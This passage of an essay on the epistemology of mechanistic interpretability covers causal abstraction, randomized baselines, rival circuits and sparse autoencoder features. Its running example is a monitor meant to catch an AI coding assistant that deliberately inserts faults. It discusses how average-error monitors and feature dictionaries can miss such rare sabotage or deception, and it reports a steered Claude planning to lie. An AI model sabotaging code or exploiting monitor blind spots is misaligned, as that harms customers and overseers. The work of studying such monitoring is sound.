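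Strictly, a surrogate either meets this condition or does not. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this leaves no room for partly correct explanations, and adds that meeting the condition is necessary for a valid interpretation but not enough. One reason it is not enough is that incompatible surrogates can sometimes all meet it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) observes that in practice researchers who study large networks aim for approximate causal abstraction and use the accuracy to measure how close they have come.

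*P* is easy to find in the toy network, but in a trained network the corresponding quantity may be spread over many units. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the shapes task by itself. The algorithm was not apparent from the network's weights, but researchers found a way to rotate its activations into new coordinates in which the algorithm fitted. High accuracy therefore supports the combination of the surrogate and the translation that links it to the network. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) accordingly treats the rule that translates interventions as part of the explanation under test.

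### One formula for several scores

These measures are all versions of the average error by which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* judges a surrogate *e*, and which it calls the surrogate's risk. In the paper's notation:

L(*e*) = E[D(*q*(C), S*ₑ*(*q*))]

C is the network together with the inputs of interest, *q*(C) is the true answer to a question *q*, S*ₑ*(*q*) is the surrogate's answer, and E stands for the average over questions. The familiar scores differ in their questions, their admissible surrogates and their measure of error, D:

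| Score | Questions | Admissible surrogates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear classifiers | Wrong labels |
| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output for this input? | Parts of the network, with the rest ablated | Distance between the output probabilities |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | What does the network output after this interchange? | Ways of matching a simple algorithm to the activations | 1 if the outputs differ, 0 if they agree |

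Interchange intervention accuracy equals 1 − L when every interchange is equally likely. For the alternates surrogate, L is 0 if the questions are about ordinary outputs and 0.5 if they are about interchanges of *P*.

Probe accuracy does not measure what the network does with the activations. A researcher who cites it as evidence of mechanism claims something they did not measure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between measurement and claim among the field's common failures.

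Under the framework, researchers choose the questions themselves, so they could pick a task on which their favourite explanation wins. They should therefore report their choice so that others can judge it. Once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact about the network which surrogate has the lowest risk.

### Comparison with a randomized network

A low error may still mean little if the same method gives a low error on a network that has learned nothing. The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that apparently responded to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

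*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model from Google. The researchers replaced its weights with random numbers, ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews, and looked for activations that correlated with whether a review was favourable. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for significance, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. As the paper points out, a correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it was not a fluke. Random layers preserve some information about a sentence, so a probe can still detect which words the sentence contained.

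The remedy is to compare the trained network with randomized copies instead of with guessing. If *B* is the number of copies, the probability of so good a score under the hypothesis that training made no difference is estimated as

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below the customary threshold of 0.05.

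On 1,000 film review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomized copies, although results in the later layers leaned toward the trained model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the copies. In a third experiment, probes on a small model called Pythia predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of this information was already present in the model's initial representations of the words, but by the last layers, probes on the trained network clearly outperformed those on its randomized copies.

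The trained BERT does contain the information, but so do the random copies. Given these results, the further claim that the network learned to compute it fails.

Randomizing the circuit is a different test from randomizing the network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size in the same network, and every circuit outperformed all 100. This shows that not just any set of connections would have done as well, but it doesn't show whether the same search would have found an equally good circuit in an untrained network.

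The coding company should run its own procedure on randomized copies of the assistant. If the resulting directions separate passing from failing programs just as well, the company has no reason to think its direction reflects anything the assistant learned. But if the original direction separates them better, that would not confirm the label "this code is wrong", because a direction that tracks clumsy programming might also do better than the copies' directions.

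### Average errors and rare dangers

All the scores in the table are averages, and an average can hide the only cases that matter. Suppose the assistant will write a million programs and will knowingly insert a fault into ten of them. One surrogate answers "no fault" every time. It is wrong on all ten dangerous questions and right on the other 999,990, so its average error is

10 / 1,000,000 = 0.00001

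A second surrogate catches all ten sabotaged programs but raises 10,000 false alarms. Its average error is 0.01, a thousand times that of the first surrogate, which never gives a warning. If the company chose by average error, it would choose the first surrogate.

Testing on a random sample is unlikely to expose the problem. A sample of 1,000 programs has only about a 1% chance of including any of the ten. A long run of tests without a failure only puts an upper limit on the failure rate.

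Geiger and colleagues note that other researchers have proposed using the largest error instead of the average. But if every answer is either right or wrong, both surrogates have a largest error of 1, because even the second is wrong when it raises a false alarm. The company also has to change the questions. If it counts only the ten dangerous programs, the first surrogate has an error of 1 and the second an error of 0. The company can then measure false alarms separately and decide how many to accept.

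Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some kinds of input and a less faithful one for others. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly propose reporting how faithful an explanation is for particular regions of the input space, since they expect no explanation to be faithful everywhere. But the company does not know which programs belong to the dangerous region, so it can give extra weight only to the kinds of sabotage it has thought of.

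### What a realist and an instrumentalist would accept

Every score covers a set of questions fixed in advance, and a good result supports claims about those questions only. An instrumentalist can easily accept this. If the purpose is to predict the toy network's outputs, the alternates surrogate is as good as the other, and measuring its interchange intervention accuracy would be wasted effort. If the purpose is to change the network's behaviour by editing *P*, the instrumentalist will insist on testing interchanges, because edits based on the alternates surrogate would be wrong half the time. An instrumentalist who wants a monitor to catch sabotage also has a practical reason to reject one that never does, even if its average error is low.

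A realist will reject probe accuracy and agreement on outputs as evidence of mechanism, however high they are. Ablation scores are slightly better evidence because they identify parts that the network uses. A realist would give most weight to interchange interventions at many points in the network and on many kinds of input, together with the layer-by-layer match that Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. Even a perfect score would only be evidence that the surrogate is true, not what makes it true, and that evidence would be weaker if a rival surrogate did equally well.

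Intermediate scores are a problem for the realist. A circuit that keeps 87 per cent of a network's performance might be approximately true, as the gas laws are, or it might be true of some sentences and false of others. Miller and colleagues found wide variation between sentences, which the single figure does not show, and this favours the second reading.

For the company's editor notes, both would accept the direction's accuracy on ordinary code as enough evidence, since the notes only have to predict which functions are faulty. For the safety monitor, both would want an interchange. The researchers could copy the reading from a run where the assistant reviews a faulty program into a run where it reviews a correct one, then see what the assistant reports. If the network uses the direction to represent "this code is wrong", the assistant should start looking for a bug that isn't there, but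 if the direction tracks clumsiness, the assistant may only suggest tidier variable names.

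## Whether the evidence can single out one true explanation

The interchange on the coding company's direction could go exactly as the label "this code is wrong" predicts and still not prove the label, because another account of the same activations might predict the same result. Philosophers speak of underdetermination when the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. Tycho Brahe's system stood in this relation to Copernicus's for more than a century. Antirealists have built a general argument on such cases. Applied to neural networks, it runs:

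1. A successful explanation of what a network does has incompatible rivals that fit the evidence equally well.
2. Further experiments would not separate the rivals.
3. Nothing else, such as simplicity, gives a reason to think one rival true and the others false.
4. Therefore nobody has good reason to believe any one of them.

The existence of rival explanations is not enough to show that evidence can't single out the true one. In the 1720s James Bradley discovered a small yearly shift in the apparent positions of the stars, which makes sense if the earth moves but not if it stands still. After that, Tycho's system, in which the earth stands still, no longer fitted the evidence as well as systems in which it moves.

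Statisticians call a question identifiable if the possible evidence would single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this concept to surrogates, calling a task identifiable if exactly one of the permitted surrogates has the lowest average error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. If several tie, more data of the same kind will not break the tie. The paper calls identifiability "the empirical precondition for realist claims", since a realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

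### Counting the rivals

In a very small network, researchers can list every candidate explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and to answer 1 if the first check succeeds and the second fails. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and to answer 1 if either check succeeds. The two methods always give the same output but compute different intermediate values. For the inputs (1, 1), both of the first method's checks succeed and both of the second method's checks fail.

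Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They tested every possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms and searching the network for places where interchange interventions agreed with one of them every time. They found 159 such places, some for each algorithm, so by the field's own standards the network computes XOR in both ways.

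As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had only one circuit with only one reading. The numbers fell when networks were trained on up to four logic gates at once, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger than these toy networks but also have far more to learn, so the results don't show whether a language model would have more or fewer explanations.

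Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places. This criterion is fair if each explanation is supposed to be the one way the network computes XOR. But the claim "these units are enough to compute XOR" can be true of all 85 circuits at once, and a realist can believe it of all of them.

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a language model, but they can look for different circuits that do the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that complete the sentences about John and Mary. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, which is 4.1 per cent of the connections found in either. With the rest of the network switched off, each circuit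 still favours the right name every time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the network's normal operation. But when they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, although nearly all of the second circuit was still there. The second circuit did not perform the task among the remaining connections, so a circuit's good performance in isolation is weak evidence of what it contributes to the intact network.

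### Too little evidence or too many mechanisms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why rival explanations can arise. The first is underspecification, where researchers haven't tested the network enough to tell the explanations apart. If they look only at the toy network's outputs, the neighbours and alternates surrogates both fit, but only one of them describes the network's steps. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour, like a lamp wired to two batteries when either would light it.

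The paper illustrates overdetermination with a network small enough to check by hand. Two units copy a single input *X*, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

*A* = *X*

*B* = *X*

*Y* = *A* or *B*

There are four possible circuits. Each one sets the units it leaves out to 0 and ignores any intervention on them.

| Circuit | Right on ordinary inputs? | Output with *X* = 0 and *A* set to 1 | Output with *X* = 0 and *B* set to 1 |
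|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit | No | 0 | 0 |
| *A* alone | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| *B* alone | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Both units | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The network itself | | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits match the network equally well on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit narrows these to two, *A* alone and *B* alone. No rule that treats the two units alike can choose between them, because swapping the units leaves the network unchanged. Setting single units by hand shows that the third, larger circuit fits best, although a preference for small circuits would have ruled it out.

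Something similar happens in real models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small language models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). Yavuz then picked twelve units and overwrote their activations with the values they take when the question is simply who the main character is. The models then tended to answer "Simba". Twelve units have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. In one model, overwriting all twelve changed the model's preference on 10 questions, and on 3 of these, two subsets with no unit in common could each change it too. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in the second model and 7 of 8 in the third. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer. The numbers are small, and the test shows which units are enough to change a model's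 answer, not how the model normally reaches one.

### How far more experiments help

The premise that further experiments would not separate rival explanations is much less plausible for neural networks than for most of what scientists study. Interpretability researchers can run the same network on the same input as often as they like, changing one activation each time, whereas a doctor cannot go back a week and try a different drug on the same patient. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers can intervene anywhere in the network, at any moment, "to arbitrarily high precision".

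New questions also help the realist's case. If some surrogate is correct on every question, adding questions can eliminate rivals but never create them. In a test on capital cities, for example, Yavuz found that setting twelve chosen units to zero cut a model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random units made almost no difference. Yavuz then gave the chosen units the values they take for other capitals, and the answer hardly changed. The model needed some signal from these units, but there was no evidence that the signal was related to the particular city. Many studies would have stopped after the first experiment and reported that the units store the answer.

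This reply has two limits. First, there are too many candidates to test them all. The standard graph of the smallest GPT-2 model has 32,491 connections and therefore 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets, a number with more than 9,700 digits. Nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the serious candidates, since a backup pathway, for example, may operate only on certain inputs. Second, an intervention can put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over whether some interventions activate dormant pathways, leading researchers to find a mechanism the network does not normally use. Defenders of the method answered this realist objection on instrumentalist grounds, replying that its explanations still allow people to predict and control the network.

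### When the mapping does the work

Every interchange intervention also depends on a mapping, the rule that matches parts of the surrogate to parts of the network. If the mapping is too permissive, a false surrogate can pass every test. Suppose the toy network for comparing shapes had an extra first layer that only copied the inputs *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. Supporters of the alternates surrogate could map "the first and third inputs differ" to the copies of *a* and *c* together. If they then copied both values from a source run into a base run, the network's output would agree with their surrogate in all 256 cases, even though the network never compares *a* with *c* and only the mapping contains that comparison.

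In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task perfectly. The proof requires that the possible inputs be countable, as texts are, and that the network be large enough to hold the algorithm. Every layer must also preserve all the information about the input, and each possible output must be reachable from some setting of that layer's activations. The result does not apply to the original toy network because *P* and *Q* do not preserve the input. *P*, for example, is 0 whether the first two shapes are both squares or both circles. Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models come close to meeting the proof's conditions.

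They also found such mappings in practice. They took language models with random weights, which cannot complete the sentences about two people, and trained a second network to act as the mapping. With this mapping, the models reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent for an algorithm that completes the sentences by checking the order of the names. An untrained network can therefore get a perfect score when the mapping is unrestricted.

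The obvious remedy is to allow only certain mappings, usually linear ones, which can rotate the activations but not calculate much with them. When Sutter and colleagues did this, accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability, as one would hope. But they say they cannot justify the restriction in general, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. The dilemma in their title is that researchers may miss what is there if they allow only linear mappings, but will find whatever they look for if they allow any mapping.

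Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose a solution in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They connect the theorem with a long-running debate about whether even a rock carries out every computation if its states are described freely enough. They accept that a network with a suitable mapping implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation, because people rarely want to explain only the runs they have already recorded. For example, a child who can tell whether two shapes or two faces match, and who has a general idea of sameness, should also be able to tell whether two arrows match. Similarly, a mapping that fits the way the system works should carry over to new inputs, while a contrived one probably will not.

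The evidence so far supports them. When Sutter and colleagues tested their trained mapping on names that were not in its training data, it failed. Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite experiments in which variables located by linear mappings helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task, such as prices in a different currency. But neither restriction is enough. The mapping that made the alternates surrogate fit is linear and works on every possible input. To exclude it, researchers have to test the next layer, where the network computes *P* by comparing *a* with *b*. The neighbours surrogate predicts what happens when someone changes *P*, while the alternates surrogate has nothing that corresponds to *P*.

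### Two analysts and one network

Underdetermination becomes a practical problem when a company has to put an explanation on file. Under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, technical documentation for high-risk systems must include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A company could try to meet this requirement with a circuit. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) investigated whether a second competent analyst, using the same software on the same network, would file a compatible explanation.

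Mahale published the plan and decision rules before running the main analysis, so the results could not influence them. The study used GPT-2 small and again tested it on the sentences about two people. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make: the objective of the circuit search, the kind of ablation, the way of corrupting the input, the faithfulness measure, the threshold that determines the circuit's size, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about its main location (early, middle or late layers) and size (sparse, moderate or distributed).

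One search objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. In 8,279 of them no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 gave a statement. If *N* is that total and *n*ₖ is the number of settings that led to statement *k*, the chance that two different settings lead to different statements is

F = 1 − (sum over *k* of *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1)) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

F was 73.2 per cent. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", made up 41.1 per cent of the total, and the next, "late layers, sparse", which contradicts it, made up 28.5 per cent. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections. The choice of faithfulness measure had the most influence, but F was still 59.4 per cent when every analyst used the same measure.

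Mahale derives a rule for regulators from this. Evidence is "filable" at a tolerance α if the most common statement accounts for at least 1 − α of the settings. Even at a tolerance of 20 per cent, that statement would need 80 per cent of the settings, nearly twice its actual share.

The settings act as Duhem's auxiliary assumptions, because no statement about early or late layers follows from the network without them. When two analysts disagree, they know that their different settings are the cause, but not which of them chose badly, if either did. An analyst who dislikes a result can often change a setting, as Poincaré changed an assumption to keep a hypothesis about light. The filability rule is useful because regulators can apply it without deciding which settings are right. But it measures agreement, and analysts who all make the same false assumption will agree on a false statement.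 Some disagreement may also be harmless. Miller and colleagues argued that the choice of ablation is part of the task's definition. If so, two analysts who chose different ablations have answered different questions.

The figure of 73.2 per cent is also an uncertain measure of underdetermination. Mahale studied one model and one task, and had not yet run a planned repetition on a second model. The circuits also differed greatly in size. With size held fixed, statements differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 42.3 per cent for random sets of connections of the same size, so the search does find something real. About a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and accuracy rose with size from 51 to 95 per cent, so many of the small ones were barely more accurate than guessing. A realist can reasonably refuse to count these as rivals, because they fit the evidence less well than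 the larger ones. Mahale's study is better evidence that current practice is unreliable than that the truth about GPT-2 cannot be known.

### Simplicity and other virtues

When choosing between theories, scientists have long considered not only fit with the evidence but also whether a theory is simple, precise and able to unify different phenomena. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed a list of such explanatory virtues for interpretability. If these virtues are signs of truth, they can give us reason to believe one explanation over others that fit the evidence equally well.

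Researchers usually measure simplicity by the size of the circuit, and this works badly. Méloux and colleagues found that size did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that anyone should reject a completely different account because it uses one more unit. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for the sentences about John and Mary with only three connections. When they forbade any one of these connections and searched again, they still found good circuits.

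A preference for small circuits is also unjustified, because a network need not store a skill in as few parts as possible. In the network with two copies of *X*, the smallest circuits left out half of what was there. There is a better case for preferring simple *algorithms*. Geiger, Harding and Icard point to evidence that people and networks both tend to generalise by finding compact descriptions of their data. A network that does well on new inputs is therefore more likely to be using a short general procedure than a long list of special cases. This gives a realist some reason to prefer the shorter of two algorithms, but not when both are equally short, as the two ways of computing XOR nearly are. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

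### Believing what the rivals share

A realist who cannot eliminate rival explanations can still believe what they have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the best evidence for this strategy. It describes 75 circuits from five language models for a task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. Some searches for circuits used common words and others used rare words. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Activations were also interchangeable between common and rare words. To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two different rules, and the circuits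 in those models did compute different things.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that the set of connections common to all their circuits kept shrinking as they collected 20 circuits for one task. The two studies used different tasks, models and search methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes repeated runs of an ordinary search, while Chen and colleagues penalised every connection they had already used. A shared core may therefore partly reflect the search method, and the fair test is to search deliberately for a circuit that lacks the core. Mahale's circuits were not interchangeable either. Their agreement on which sentences they got right was only 0.015, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

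Rival explanations can assign the same role to entirely different parts of a network. The circuits *A* alone and *B* alone have no unit in common, but both carry a copy of the input to the output. Someone who follows Worrall in believing only in structure can believe that much. But rival explanations may share only the behaviour they explain. The two ways of computing XOR always give the same output and have little else in common. A realist who believes only in that shared behaviour believes no more about the network's mechanism than van Fraassen's agnostic does.

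Both *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting every explanation that fits, together with the evidence that would narrow the set down. "The network uses *A*, *B* or both" is less satisfying than a single circuit, but it is true and can be safer to act on. If the coding company finds three directions that all pass its tests for "this code is wrong", it can monitor all three and block a program when any of them gives a high reading, though this will cause more false alarms. If the assistant represents faults in more than one place, this protects customers only if the company has found every place.

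## Whether the features named in explanations exist in the network

A company that monitors three directions for faulty code assumes that each belongs to its assistant. This assumption is open to doubt if the directions come from a sparse autoencoder, which finds features in any network. Some of the labels that language models give these features are alarming. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. They reported features for secrecy, manipulation, biding one's time and treacherous turns, which people often call deception features.

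Calling something a deception feature involves three claims: its activations carry information about deception, the network uses that information to produce its output, and the information is about deception rather than spy stories or office gossip. As with probes, accurate predictions support only the first claim. The second requires interventions, and the third requires cases where "deception" and rival labels predict different things. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, draws similar distinctions and notes that a feature can remain useful for control even when the account of its mechanism is wrong.

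Even if all three claims hold, the model may not be deceiving anyone. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. For example, the texts that most activate their "treacherous turns" feature include a complaint about companies that bring in advertising once they dominate a market.

Researchers can test whether a feature exists in the network by manipulating the feature, rebuilding the dictionary to see whether the feature reappears, and running the same method on an untrained network.

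### What steering shows

Steering means holding a feature at a chosen strength while the network runs. When Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded strength, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they held a secrecy feature at five times its highest recorded strength, Claude planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Both features are real by Hacking's standard, which counts something as real if people can use it to produce effects.

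One feature comes close to what the coding company wants. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not on spelling mistakes in English prose, and it also responded to division by zero. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation on a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they pushed it far below zero on a faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have given without the bug and, with a slightly different prompt, rewrote the code correctly. They had labelled the feature only from where it was active, so these results were new predictions of the kind the no-miracles argument relies on. The results do not show that the feature covers every kind of error, and the researchers suspect that other features represent other kinds.

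Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried similar experiments on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta. Many worked. For example, raising a coffee feature made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But raising a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only at double the strength. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic output, and steering late layers did little. These are selected cases, so they show that failures are easy to find but not how common they are.

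The coffin in the title refers to a different feature, labeled "references to coffee". This feature is also active on "coffin", and when the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model used words like "casket" instead. The feature apparently tracks the letters "coff". The manipulation succeeded, much as the engineer who believed in caloric succeeded in making steam, and its success refuted the label. Tests on sentences about breakfast alone would not have exposed the error.

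A push can also succeed through a dormant pathway, as critics of interventions worry. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample of this kind, and a small invented network can illustrate it. Suppose an assistant warns of a bug whenever *t* + *w* is at least 0.5. The activation *t* is 1 for faulty programs and 0 for correct ones, while *w* is always 0 in ordinary use. Another activation, *u*, is also 1 for faulty programs, but no later part of the network uses it.

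Researchers suspect that the assistant detects bugs through the direction that combines *u* and *w* equally. They copy the value along this direction from a faulty program, where (*u*, *w*) is (1, 0), into a correct program, where (*u*, *w*) is (0, 0). The correct program's values become (0.5, 0.5), so *t* + *w* reaches 0.5 and the assistant warns of a bug that isn't there. The researchers conclude that the assistant detects bugs through this direction, although it does so through *t*.

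The company's interchange on "this code is wrong" could mislead it in the same way. In the example, checking *w* would expose the problem, because it stays at 0 for ordinary programs. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest controls such as using values that occur naturally, making edits of the same size elsewhere, and measuring effects on unrelated behaviour. Ten times a feature's maximum is not a value that occurs naturally, so the Golden Gate result is weaker evidence about Claude's ordinary workings than it looks.

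### What the dictionary leaves out

A sum of features rarely equals the activations exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent in the error.

This error can distort an experiment. Suppose the activations are (5, 3.5) and the dictionary's sum is (5, 3), with one feature contributing (0, 2). If researchers switch that feature off and give the network the edited sum, (5, 1), part of any change in its output comes from the missing (0, 0.5). Adding the error back gives (5, 1.5), so any change in output comes only from removing the feature.

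The missing part can also contain information the network has learned. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary. Common concepts usually had a feature, and rare ones often did not. They would expect to need about a billion working features to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion word fragments. This could make deception hard to find, because a state that arises only when a model sabotages a customer's code may hardly ever occur in the text used to train the dictionary. A combination of broader features might still represent that state, but nobody would find it by searching the labels.

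Larger dictionaries reduce the error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-2 with reconstructions from dictionaries of different sizes. They compared the resulting loss in predictive performance with the loss from setting that layer's activations to their average. A dictionary of 768 features avoided 88 per cent of that loss, and one of 98,304 features avoided 97 per cent.

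Replacement models substitute features at many layers, so errors accumulate. Anthropic's researchers used them in 2025 to trace how features influence one another. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes how a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activates features for capitals, states and Texas, which lead to "Austin". When the Anthropic team replaced the Texas features with features for California, the original model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model uses these features. But the largest replacement model the team built for a small 18-layer network chose the same next word fragment as the original only about half the time.

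To explain a particular answer, the team therefore corrects the replacement model for that prompt. It adds the error back at each layer and copies the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions in the text. These corrections guarantee that the output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features exist in the network. The resulting diagram shows the errors as unlabeled parts, and the more influence runs through them, the less the diagram explains. Later work by the same group began to explain the attention patterns as well.

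### Whether the same features return

If features belong to the network, two people who look for them separately should find the same ones. But dictionary training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers can lead to different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier studies that found substantial differences between dictionaries trained on the same data. One of these studies found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction and, as groups, occupy similar spaces each time, much as surveyors can describe the same field with axes running north and east or north-east and south-east. A selective realist could believe in the shared space and remain agnostic about the individual directions, but the labels in explanations are attached to those directions.

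Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data and paired the features from smaller runs with those of a reference dictionary trained on 500 million word fragments. A feature counted as a strict match only if its directions for reading the activations and for rebuilding them both closely resembled its partner's. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, 2 per cent of features matched with 5 million fragments, 17 per cent with 25 million and 29 per cent with 50 million. For another type, the share rose from 28 to 47 per cent over the same range.

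Reconstruction came close to the reference long before the features did. One of the looser pairs matched a feature for medical topics, particularly cancer, with a feature for mathematical expressions and code. The features matched better with more data, which gives realists some reassurance, but a team that reports a deception feature from a single run has not shown that another team would find it.

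The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be broken into smaller parts. To test completeness, they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. To test whether features have parts, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the features of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others.

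The training objective encourages compound features. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, so that a blue square activates two. A larger one has room for nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Because training rewards using few features at a time, it favours the nine combined features, even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

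A feature can be real even if it splits into several in a larger dictionary. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude became eleven in the largest, much as a country on one map is divided into provinces on another. Absorption is a worse problem. It occurs when a general feature stops activating wherever a more specific one is active. In Grindrod's example, a feature for women's names becomes a feature for women's names other than Lily. A deception feature might similarly fail to activate for a kind of deception that has its own feature.

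In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how often features miss text they should respond to. They had a language model write new passages resembling those that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored highly, 82 responded to half the passages or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which passages were generated, found the missed ones nearly as similar to the originals as real examples were. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Most well-labelled features responded reliably, but a safety monitor must be able to treat a low reading as evidence that a concept is absent, and a good label does not guarantee this.

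### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Tests on networks with random weights can cast doubt on sparse autoencoders, as they did on probes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes, some with trained weights and some with random ones. In many settings, the autoencoders from the two groups scored similarly on reconstruction and on how well automatic labels predicted the features' activity.

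As with the probes, the words of a text probably survive the random layers, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, in addition to routine comparisons with random networks. The Golden Gate feature should score high on such a measure. It responds to the bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. It is hard to see how random weights could connect all these.

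Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but made parts of the dictionary random. One version fixed the features' directions at random values, another fixed the patterns that activate the features, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. Successful editing is therefore weak evidence that training the dictionary found the network's own directions.

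But the third version is less random than it sounds, because training could still change its directions considerably. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its start.

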